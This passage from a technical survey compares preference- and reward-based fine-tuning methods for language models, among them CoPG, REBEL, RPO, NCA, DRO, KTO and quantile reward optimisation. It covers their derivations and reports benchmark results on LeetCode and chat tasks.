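( R(y) − R(y′) − β · [ log(π(y)/π_t(y)) − log(π(y′)/π_t(y′)) ] )²

Gao and colleagues write β as 1/η. They use the same score difference as CoPG for the target, but measure the gap from the latest policy instead of a fixed reference. The trained model becomes π_{t+1}, and the process repeats with new responses.

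REBEL moves the reference every round, so β controls the size of each step rather than the total distance from the original model. If each regression is solved exactly, every round multiplies the probabilities by exp(R/β) and rescales them. Ten rounds at β = 1 therefore produce the same policy as a single regression from the starting model at β = 0.1. The distance from the original model depends on the number of rounds unless the reward itself includes a penalty for that distance.

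Gao and colleagues show that solving the regression exactly reproduces mirror descent, a standard optimisation method with known convergence rates. They also show that one Gauss-Newton step on the regression gives the update used by natural policy gradient, which measures the size of an update by the change in the policy rather than in the weights. That step requires a matrix calculation that is impractical for a large model, so REBEL uses ordinary gradient descent on the squared error. If each regression is solved well, the resulting policy is guaranteed in theory to perform comparably to any policy that the collected data cover.

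On TL;DR, a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with REBEL outperformed models trained with PPO, DPO and RLOO. In image generation, REBEL improved faster than PPO early on and ended at a similar level. REBEL's language experiments, like CoPG's, mainly used learned rewards. The next section covers a test of REBEL on LeetCode programming problems.

### Matching the scores with a logistic loss

The squared error is one of several ways to fit a gap to a score difference. Researchers at NVIDIA proposed reward-aware preference optimisation (RPO), which trains β·h to match a scaled score difference under a chosen measure of distance. Sun and colleagues compared two measures. With two responses, the squared error gives the CoPG loss, apart from the scaling. The other measure converts β·h and the scaled score difference into probabilities with the logistic function and computes a KL divergence between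 them. This gives the DPO loss with the soft label σ(R − R′), plus a constant.

Both versions have their minimum at the same gap, but their gradients differ when the error is large. If a pair has a scaled score difference of 10 and a gap of 0, the gradient with respect to β·h has magnitude 10 for the squared error and about 0.5 for the logistic version. With the squared loss, a few pairs with extreme scores can therefore dominate a batch.

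Sun and colleagues tested these losses on Llama 3 models with prompts from real conversations. A 340-billion-parameter reward model served as the true judge. It supplied the training scores and decided how often each trained model's responses beat those of the supervised model it started from:

| Training | Responses per prompt | Uses score sizes | Win rate, 8B model | Win rate, 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
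| Offline DPO | 2 | no | 70.5% | 81.7% |
| Offline RPO, logistic | 2 | yes | 69.1% | 78.7% |
| Offline RPO, squared | 2 | yes | 63.3% | 72.1% |
| Online RPO, logistic | 4 | yes | 78.6% | 85.7% |
| Online RPO, squared | 4 | yes | 77.9% | 78.5% |

The 8B figures average three runs, but each 70B figure comes from a single run.

This contradicts the ranking in the CoPG paper. The squared loss on scores did clearly worse than DPO, and even the logistic version gained nothing from the scores in offline training. This may be because the pairs combined the highest-scoring response with a random other one, so most of the useful information may have been in the order. Win rates also ignore KL divergence, so they don't penalise a method for moving further from the reference. The missing penalty cannot fully explain the contradiction, since the TL;DR comparison also ranked methods by reward alone. The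 evidence that score differences beat rankings is therefore mixed for learned rewards on general text.

Fresh responses helped more consistently than scores did. The online squared method, which is equivalent to RLOO, broke down partway through training in one of its plotted runs, while the logistic version stayed stable in all of its plotted runs.

The quality of the scores mattered even more. When a reward model trained on the preference pairs replaced the true judge, the 70B model won only about 53% of comparisons after online training. The learned reward kept rising while the judge's score fell.

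### Classifying responses by their scores

Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, treat training as a classification problem. Imagine K responses to a prompt, of which one comes from the optimal policy and the others from the reference policy. Their InfoNCA method trains the model to identify the one from the optimal policy. For response i, the correct probability is

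exp(R_i/α) / Σ_j exp(R_j/α)

where α is a temperature that sets the scale of the scores. The model's own prediction has the same form, with β·u(y_i) in place of R_i/α, and the loss is the cross-entropy between the two.

At the minimum of the loss, β times the gap between any two responses equals their score difference divided by α, so αβ is the KL weight. With two responses, InfoNCA is DPO with soft labels. As α shrinks to zero, the label for the higher-scoring response approaches 1, and the loss approaches the ordinary DPO loss.

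InfoNCA still controls only relative probabilities. A second method, NCA, classifies one response at a time: did it come from the optimal policy or the reference policy? The loss for a group is

−Σ_i [ w_i · log σ(β·u(y_i)) + (1/K) · log σ(−β·u(y_i)) ]

where w_i is the softmax weight above. The first term raises each response's probability and the second lowers it. Their balance gives a separate target for each response, β·u(y_i) = log(K·w_i). The highest-scoring response always has a weight of at least 1/K, so its target is never negative and the loss has no incentive to make it less likely than under the reference policy.

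NCA obtains these individual targets by estimating the partition function from the group. With α = 1, a response that scores 8 has a target of 0 if the other three also score 8, but about 1.2 if they score 6, 5 and 5. The target therefore depends on the other responses in the group, a source of error that pairwise score differences avoid.

Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback, which has four responses to each prompt with GPT-4 scores from 0 to 10. On MT-bench, a conversation benchmark scored by GPT-4, InfoNCA reached 7.63 and NCA 7.52, compared with 7.45 for IPO and 7.34 for DPO. DPO and IPO used only the best response and one other for each prompt, so part of this advantage may come from the extra responses. DPO reached 7.38 when it used all six pairs of responses to each prompt.

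The difference was larger in an experiment on reasoning, which used preference pairs without scores. Across eight tests of reasoning, mathematics and code, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 24.5 before preference training, 25.5 after DPO and 35.7 after NCA. For a larger Mixtral model, DPO lowered the average from 56.3 to 50.1, while NCA raised it to 57.9. Both methods used the same binary labels, so NCA's advantage over DPO must come from how it treats the probabilities of individual responses.

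The methods compare as follows:

| Method | What the loss fits | Type of loss |
|---|---|---|
| IPO | β·h to 1/2 | squared |
| CoPG | β·h to the score difference | squared |
| REBEL | β times the gap from the latest policy to the score difference | squared, in rounds |
| RPO | β·h to the scaled score difference | squared or logistic |
| InfoNCA | the probability that each response in a group is the optimal policy's | classification among K responses |
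| NCA | the probability that a single response is the optimal policy's | binary classification |

### From pairs to groups

Developers often sample more than two responses to a prompt. Cohere's *Command A* (2025), a technical report on the company's language models, gives CoPG in a form for k responses:

1/(k − 1) · Σ_{i>j} ( R_β(y_i) − R_β(y_j) )²

With k = 2, this is the pairwise loss. With more responses, it compares every pair in the group and equals k times the sample variance of the responses' regularised rewards. At the optimal policy, R_β(y) is the same for every response to a prompt, so the variance is zero. Training reduces the variance until the policy's log-ratios account for all the differences in score.

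The version of RPO for several responses subtracts the other responses' average from each score and each log-ratio before comparing the two. The resulting loss is also proportional to this variance, so it differs only in scale. When the responses come from the current policy, its gradient is the RLOO gradient. Replacing the logistic function with a softmax extends the logistic version of RPO to several responses and gives the InfoNCA loss plus a constant.

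A larger group provides more comparisons from the same number of scores, but the benefit is uncertain. Sun and colleagues found no significant improvement from using four offline responses instead of two. With the squared loss, the 8B model's win rate fell from 63.3% to 60.1%, while the 70B model's rose from 72.1% to 76.1%. Chen and colleagues did find a gain on UltraFeedback, where they always kept the best response and varied how many of the others they included. Averaged over two methods and two benchmarks, the score rose from 81.9 with two responses to 83.5 with four. UltraFeedback's responses come from several different models, whereas Sun and colleagues' all came from one, so UltraFeedback's additional responses may have offered more variety.

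### Use in released models

NVIDIA used the offline, pairwise version of RPO with the logistic distance to train Nemotron-4-340B-Instruct. For Command A, a 111-billion-parameter model whose weights it released in 2025, Cohere used CoPG whenever it had a reward to optimise, whether from a reward model or from a check such as a test suite. It ran CoPG either offline or with new responses from the policy.

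Command A's training includes the case that motivated CoPG. Cohere trained separate expert models for different skills and then merged their weights. In the last stage of the code expert's training, which was offline, the reward for each program was the fraction of unit tests it passed. A response without a valid block of code received −1. Cohere generated at least four tests for each program. This stage also included preference pairs for style, documentation and formatting, which tests cannot measure.

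Offline training on these scores needed extra measures to stay stable. Cohere started from a merge of several models, which worked better than starting from a single fine-tuned one. It also mixed in steps of ordinary supervised training, and afterwards merged the trained model with the starting model.

Cohere still used preference methods alongside CoPG. It chose IPO for the safety expert after finding that IPO performed about as well as DPO and that SLiC struck a worse balance between refusing too much and too little. In the final phase of training, Cohere alternated between offline preference training and online CoPG with two responses per prompt. The offline part again included code, but this time Cohere converted the test results into pairs, preferring a program that passed every test to one that failed.

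Command A therefore shows that a developer can use a pairwise regression to train a large model on pass rates. Cohere's account does not compare the code expert with one trained on ranked pairs from the same tests, so it does not show how much the scores themselves contributed.

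## Training on single scored responses

Regression on score differences uses the scores themselves, but it still needs two responses to every prompt. Much feedback covers only one response, such as a user's thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a chatbot's answer, or a log of one program and its test results. Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, point out that such data are far more plentiful than comparisons, and that comparisons get harder for raters as models improve and both responses become good.

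The first step in the derivation of DPO gave an equation for a single response:

β · log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) = R(x, y) − β · log Z(x)

Subtracting the rewards of two responses to the same prompt cancels the partition function Z(x), but it remains when the loss uses a single response. The term β · log Z(x) then acts as a threshold. A response should become more likely than under the reference policy if its reward is above this value, and less likely if its reward is below it. For example, a program that passes 60% of its tests may be above the threshold on a hard problem and below it on an easy one. A loss that includes the threshold can raise the probabilities of two good responses together, or lower those of two bad ones, which the pairwise losses cannot do.

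### Estimating the partition function from rewards

Z(x) is the average of exp(R/β) over responses from the reference policy, so it depends only on the distribution of their rewards, as Matrenok and colleagues stress. A developer who knows that distribution can calculate Z(x) without knowing anything else about the responses.

A pass-or-fail reward makes this easy to see. If the reference policy passes with probability p, then

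Z(x) = 1 − p + p · exp(1/β)

With p = 0.2 and β = 0.5, Z is 0.8 + 0.2 · 7.39, or about 2.28, and the threshold is 0.41. The optimal policy multiplies the probability of each passing program by 7.39/2.28 = 3.24 and that of each failing program by 1/2.28 = 0.44, so the pass rate rises from 20% to about 65%.

Sampling works well here. With 100 programs from the reference policy, the standard error of p is 0.04, and an error of that size in p moves the threshold by about 0.06.

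Rewards with a long right tail are much harder. If they follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the standard error of log Z estimated from n samples is approximately

√( (exp(s²/β²) − 1) / n )

For s = 1, an error of 0.1 requires about 170 samples at β = 1 and about 5,400 at β = 0.5. At β = 0.1, even an error of 1 requires about e^100 samples. The figure of 10^40 mentioned earlier comes from this calculation, though e^100 is closer to 10^43. At this β, the responses that contribute most to the average score about ten standard deviations above the mean.

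Using the same threshold for every prompt doesn't solve the problem. Suppose β is 0.5 and the reference policy solves an easy problem 90% of the time and a hard one 5% of the time. The correct thresholds are 0.95 and 0.14. If a developer uses their average, 0.55, for both, the target probabilities add up to 226% on the easy problem and 44% on the hard one. No policy can meet the targets on the easy problem. A policy can meet those on the hard problem only if the data leave some responses unscored, and it must then move the missing 56% to those responses.

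### Learning the threshold along with the policy

Direct reward optimisation (DRO), the method of Richemond and colleagues, trains a second network V(x) to predict the threshold. It minimises

½ · E[ ( R(x, y) − V(x) − β · log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) )² ]

over the policy and V together. (The paper writes τ for β.)

The loss is zero when π is the optimal policy and V is β · log Z. This is the only solution under the same support condition as for contrastive policy gradient (CoPG), because the policy's probabilities add up to one only if exp(V/β) equals Z. The loss does not explicitly tie V to the policy, so the two networks can learn separately.

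For a fixed policy, the V(x) that minimises the DRO loss is the average of the regularised reward, R − β · log(π/π_ref), over the responses to x in the data. CoPG uses the same baseline but estimates it from a single sample, the second response in each pair. If V(x) is set to the exact average, the DRO loss becomes the variance of the regularised reward across a prompt's responses, which is the group version of the CoPG loss up to a scale factor.

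An inaccurate V harms the policy most in offline training. Richemond and colleagues derive an upper bound on the resulting policy error, which grows with the error in V and with the mismatch between the policy and the data distribution. If the policy matches the data distribution, the bound is zero for any V, just as a baseline causes no bias in on-policy training.

The uniqueness result assumes that the loss averages over all responses to each prompt. If each prompt has only one response, a large enough V network could reach zero loss by memorising the scores while the policy stays at the reference. DRO therefore depends on V generalising between similar prompts in this case. The experiments did not test single-response data, the hardest case, because they used UltraFeedback, which has several scored responses per prompt.

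Those experiments used T5 models with 770 million and 3 billion parameters as policies, and Google's PaLM 2 judged their answers. DRO beat the supervised starting model in 78.9% of comparisons at the smaller size and 81.5% at the larger. One variant used a single value of V for the whole batch, which amounts to assuming the same Z for every prompt. In shorter runs with the smaller model, this reduced the win rate against the starting model from 76.6% to 72.1%. The drop was modest, perhaps because the policy can still learn a good deal from the order of the scores. Sharing one network between the policy and V did far more harm, reducing the win rate to 55.5%.

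### Leaving the partition function out

Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) in 2024. It needs only a label of "desirable" or "undesirable" for each response, and takes its form from prospect theory, a psychological account of how people weigh gains and losses. Faye, Azzag and Lebbah (2025), in *Value-Free Policy Optimization via Reward Partitioning*, set out the loss. Let u(y) be log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) and let z₀ be the current KL divergence from the reference policy. The value of a response is

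- λ_D · σ(β · (u(y) − z₀)) if it is desirable
- λ_U · σ(β · (z₀ − u(y))) if it is undesirable

and training maximises the average value. The weights λ_D and λ_U let a developer penalise bad responses more heavily than good ones are rewarded.

The reference point z₀ replaces the threshold but contains no information about the prompt's rewards. Richemond and colleagues describe KTO as assuming a constant Z and argue that this biases the policy. Matrenok and colleagues say instead that KTO drops Z and maximises a different quantity, human utility, for which Z is irrelevant.

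On either description, KTO does not aim at the KL-regularised optimum. Suppose a share q of users like a response and both weights are 1. Its average value is then

(2q − 1) · σ(β · (u(y) − z₀)) + 1 − q

With z₀ held fixed, this keeps rising with u(y) if q is above one half and keeps falling if q is below. So u(y) has no finite target whether 51% or 99% of users like the response, although the upward push is weaker at 51%.

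KTO needs a label, so a numerical score has to be converted into one first. Richemond and colleagues labelled a response desirable if its score was above the average of its training batch. DRO won 63.4% of comparisons with this version of KTO at the smaller model size and 57.5% at the larger, with standard deviations of about one point over five sets of 1,000 prompts. The comparison does not isolate one difference between the methods, because this version of KTO lacked both Z and the size of each score. Its labels also partly reflected how easy each prompt was, since a batch contains many prompts.

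### Summing over the logged responses

Faye and colleagues object that training two networks jointly makes DRO unstable. Richemond and colleagues had found it fairly robust, with win rates between 78.4% and 78.9% over a tenfold range of learning rates. Faye's alternative is reward partitioning optimisation, which replaces V with an estimate from the dataset. (Its abbreviation, RPO, is also that of NVIDIA's reward-aware preference optimisation, a different method.) For each prompt, it computes

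Ẑ(x) = Σ_j π_ref(y_j|x) · exp(R(x, y_j)/β)

where the sum covers the responses to that prompt in the dataset. Training then regresses the log-ratio of each response on (R − β · log Ẑ)/β.

This sum is the definition of Z with nearly all its terms missing, not an average over samples from the reference policy. The resulting target probabilities, π_ref(y_j|x) · exp(R_j/β)/Ẑ(x), sum to 1 across the logged responses alone, so a policy that matched them would generate only those responses.

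Suppose the reference policy gives each of two logged answers a log-probability of −40, their rewards are 1 and 0, and β is 1. The targets are then 73% for the better answer and 27% for the worse one. Their ratio is correct because Ẑ is the same for both, but both answers should still be extremely unlikely. If a prompt has only one logged response, the reward cancels and the target is a probability of 1, even for a terrible answer. By this formula, the method is closer to reward-weighted imitation than to solving the KL-regularised problem.

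It can still produce good models, because imitating good responses often helps and training stops long before reaching such targets. Faye and colleagues trained several kinds of language model on UltraFeedback and report that their method consistently outperformed supervised fine-tuning, KTO and DRO.

### Quantile rewards

Matrenok and colleagues, at the Swiss university EPFL, avoid estimating Z by changing the reward. Their quantile reward policy optimisation (QRPO) works as follows:

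1. For each prompt, the reference model writes n responses, and the reward function scores them.
2. Each training response gets a new reward, the fraction of those n scores that are no higher than its own.
3. The loss uses the exact partition function for the new reward, and training regresses the log-ratio of each response on its target.

Written for an unlimited number of reference samples, the new reward is the quantile

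R_q(x, y) = P_{y′∼π_ref}( R(x, y′) ≤ R(x, y) )

If the original scores are continuous, the quantiles of the reference policy's own responses are spread uniformly between 0 and 1, whatever the prompt or the scoring scale. One in ten of its responses is in its own top 10%, for instance. Averaging exp(t/β) over a uniform distribution gives

Z_q = β · (exp(1/β) − 1)

This number depends only on β, so the developer can compute it before training. The loss is

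E[ ( R_q(x, y) − β · log Z_q − β · log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) )² ]

At β = 0.1, the threshold β · log Z_q is 0.77. A response at the 90th percentile has a target log-ratio of (0.9 − 0.77)/0.1 = 1.3, so it should become 3.7 times as likely. A median response should fall to about a fifteenth of its original probability, and the best possible response should become ten times as likely. The optimal policy draws 63% of its responses from the original top 10%.

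The quantile still needs estimating, but the error is manageable. The estimate is correct on average, and its standard error is at most 0.5/√n, or 0.11 with 20 reference samples. These samples only need to be generated and scored once, before training, and they can also serve as training data.

It is normal for most training responses to become less likely under this loss. At β = 0.01 the threshold is 0.95, so only 5% of the reference policy's responses should become more likely. Matrenok and colleagues tracked a dataset in which the average quantile was 0.91 for preferred responses and 0.45 for rejected ones. At β = 0.1, the preferred responses became more likely and the rejected ones less likely, but at β of 0.01 or below, both became less likely, as expected from the thresholds.

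### What the quantile keeps and discards

QRPO accepts a raw score but maximises a response's rank, on a scale from 0 to 1, among the reference policy's responses. Suppose the reference policy's programs for one problem pass between 88% and 92% of the tests, and those for another pass anything from none to all. Moving from the middle of the range to the top raises a program's rank by 0.5 in both cases, although it adds only 2 percentage points to the pass rate for the first problem.

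This helps when the scale of a score is arbitrary. As with ranked pairs, it makes no difference whether the reward is an entailment probability or its logarithm. The value of β also means the same thing for different rewards.

A developer who wants another shape can apply a function f to the quantile. The partition function is then

Z_f = ∫₀¹ exp(f(t)/β) dt

which is one integral for the whole dataset. Taking f to be the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function gives rewards with a bell-shaped distribution, and Z_f = exp(1/(2β²)). If the original scores had that shape on every prompt, this restores them up to their mean and spread.

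With f(t) = log t, the optimal policy is equivalent to sampling N = 1/β + 1 responses and keeping the best, so β = 0.1 gives the best of 11. Matrenok and colleagues show that when β is small, all smooth, strictly increasing functions with a finite value and a non-zero slope at t = 1 lead to nearly the same policy, once β is scaled to match the slope. The plain quantile therefore also approximates best-of-N. In preliminary experiments, the logarithm did slightly worse than the plain quantile, so functions with similar optimal policies can still give different results in training.

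No single f can restore the raw scores if their distribution varies between prompts. Each prompt would need its own function, and finding that function requires learning the reference distribution in detail, including the rare high scores that make Z hard to estimate.

Ties cause a different problem. Under a pass-or-fail reward, passing programs have a quantile of 1 and failing ones have a quantile of 1 − p, where p is the reference policy's pass rate. The difference between them is therefore p instead of 1, so QRPO raises the odds of passing by less when passing is rarer. With p = 0.2 and β = 0.5, the optimal pass rate is 27% under quantile rewards, compared with 65% under the original reward. With p = 0.02 and the same β, quantile rewards raise the odds of passing by only 4%.

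The uniform formula for Z also fails when there are few distinct scores. Matrenok and colleagues give a second version that computes Z from how often each score occurs among the reference samples. They recommend it for rewards with fewer than about ten possible values but did not test it.

### The same optimum as IPO

QRPO's quantile and IPO's win probability are derived differently, but the formulas in the two papers imply that they are equal under certain conditions. Azar and colleagues define the win probability as the average of p(y ≻ y′) over responses y′ from μ.

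Suppose a continuous score R decides every preference, so that the response with the higher score always wins. Then p(y ≻ y′) is 1 if R(y′) is below R(y) and 0 if it is above, and ties have probability zero. Suppose also that μ is the reference policy. The average becomes

p(y ≻ μ) = P_{y′∼π_ref}( R(y′) ≤ R(y) ) = R_q(y)

IPO's optimal policy is proportional to π_ref · exp(p(y ≻ μ)/β), and QRPO's is proportional to π_ref · exp(R_q/β). At the same β, these are the same policy. IPO's partition function in this case is also β · (exp(1/β) − 1), although its pairwise loss can be calculated without it.

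So a method that takes scores as input can have the same target as one that uses only rankings, because the quantile discards the distances between scores and IPO's labels don't contain them.

The two losses still use data differently. With one reference sample, QRPO's estimated quantile is 1 if the training response scores at least as high as that sample and 0 otherwise, which is a preference label comparing the response with a sample from π_ref. IPO also replaces a win probability with a single label, but its label is correct only on average over pairs drawn independently from μ. QRPO compares each response with separate reference samples, so its target is correct on average for every response, including one that a person or another model wrote. QRPO therefore keeps the optimum when a dataset's pairs are chosen unevenly, while IPO's loss can miss it.

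The equality does not hold when responses tie. If a coin flip decides each tie, the win probabilities of passing and failing programs under IPO differ by one half for any p, whereas their quantiles under QRPO differ by p. In the example with p = 0.2 and β = 0.5, the optimal pass rate is 40% under IPO, 27% under QRPO and 65% under the original reward.

### Results on LeetCode

Matrenok and colleagues tested QRPO on programming problems from LeetCode, a practice site for coding interviews. The reward was the fraction of tests a program passed, with up to 100 tests per problem. They rejected a binary reward partly because their theory assumes continuous scores. Another reason was that some tests cover edge cases the problem statement leaves open, so a sound program could fail a single test and score 0.

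The researchers started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had been through supervised fine-tuning. It wrote 20 programs for each of about 2,600 training problems, and the researchers randomly grouped each problem's programs into ten pairs. They tested every method offline on the same training programs, with three learning rates and three values of β. DPO used the ranking within each pair, as did SimPO, a variant of DPO that divides a response's log-probability by its length and uses no reference policy. REBEL used the difference in pass rates within each pair, and QRPO used each program's quantile among 20 reference programs. The researchers ran only the first round of REBEL, with a fixed reference, which makes its loss the same as CoPG's.

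| Training | Average pass rate |
|---|---|
| None | 20.9% ± 0.5 |
| Imitating correct solutions | 18.8% ± 1.1 |
| SimPO | 22.3% ± 1.4 |
| REBEL | 26.1% ± 1.8 |
| DPO | 30.2% ± 1.4 |
| QRPO | 32.7% ± 1.0 |

The figures are the average share of tests passed, not the share of problems solved. The errors are standard deviations over three evaluations of the same trained model, so they leave out the variation between training runs, which the researchers lacked the resources to measure. Because of this omission and the small test set of about 110 problems, QRPO's 2.5-point lead over DPO is tentative.

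DPO beat REBEL by 4.1 points, although REBEL used the pass rates and DPO used only their order. CoPG's inventors expected score regression to gain more on rewards of this kind, but this result suggests the opposite. The search over β may explain part of the result. REBEL's three values were 0.0001, 0.01 and 1, which set target gaps of 10,000, 100 and 1 for a pair in which one program passes every test and the other passes none. DPO's three values were much closer together.

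QRPO trained on single responses where REBEL used pairs, but it also replaced the pass rates with quantiles. No run tried quantile differences in a pairwise loss, so QRPO's lead over REBEL does not show that single responses are better than pairs.

Ties between rewards may have worsened QRPO's results. When all 20 reference programs fail every test, another program that fails every test gets a quantile of 1. At β = 0.01, the published loss then trains the model to make this program 100 times as likely. The version for rewards that take only a few values would instead aim to leave its probability unchanged.

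### Results on chat and length

The chat experiments used the same Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, with prompts from UltraFeedback and from Magpie-Air, a synthetic dataset. The reward model ArmoRM provided the scores. Each method had 225 training runs across the study. AlpacaEval 2 compares a model's answers with GPT-4's, and the table shows the win rates after a statistical correction for answer length.

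| Model and dataset | Start | DPO | SimPO | REBEL | QRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Magpie-Air | 18.1% | 47.7% | 49.2% | 46.3% | 50.6% |
| Llama, UltraFeedback | 18.1% | 39.4% | 47.0% | 39.5% | 49.8% |
| Mistral, Magpie-Air | 27.6% | 42.1% | 44.0% | 40.7% | 44.4% |
| Mistral, UltraFeedback | 27.2% | 38.8% | 38.8% | 31.5% | 38.8% |

QRPO came first or tied for first in every row, but its lead was clear only with Llama. Without the length correction, DPO did better than QRPO in both Mistral rows. REBEL was last or nearly last throughout, so training on score differences brought no gain over training on rankings in chat either.

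These models were also far from the theoretical optimum. QRPO's best chat results came at β = 0.0003. On Magpie-Air it used a single reference sample per prompt, so each quantile was 0 or 1. The target log-ratio was therefore about −3,300 for a response that lost to its reference sample and 8 for one that won. One pass through the data cannot bring the log-ratio close to −3,300, and at the start of training the updates weighted losing responses about 400 times as heavily as winning ones. Matrenok and colleagues observed that models trained at such low values of β improved quickly and later degraded sharply. For large training pipelines, they recommend a higher β and several rounds with fresh samples.

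More reference samples helped when the training responses came from the starting model. When the responses came from a stronger model, as in Magpie-Air, one to three samples were enough, because most of those responses scored near the top of the reference distribution.

The researchers also looked for length bias, the tendency of preference-trained models to favour long answers. For the best Llama model from each method on Magpie-Air, they compared β · log(π/π_ref), the reward each policy implicitly maximises, with the answer's length relative to the reference model's answers to the same prompt. Longer answers had higher implicit rewards under DPO and SimPO, but not under QRPO or REBEL. SimPO shortened the answers overall but did not remove the trend.

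Matrenok and colleagues suggest that converting ArmoRM's scores into binary preferences loses the adjustment its developers had made to counteract length bias. That explanation fits REBEL, which trained on the score differences. It fits QRPO less well, because with one reference sample QRPO's reward on this dataset was itself a binary comparison. QRPO differed from DPO in comparing each response with a random sample from the reference model, while DPO's pairs on Magpie-Air set the best of five responses against the worst.

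The result may not extend to other data either. On UltraFeedback, QRPO's Llama model won 65.6% of comparisons before the length correction and 49.8% after it. The drop suggests that its answers were long.
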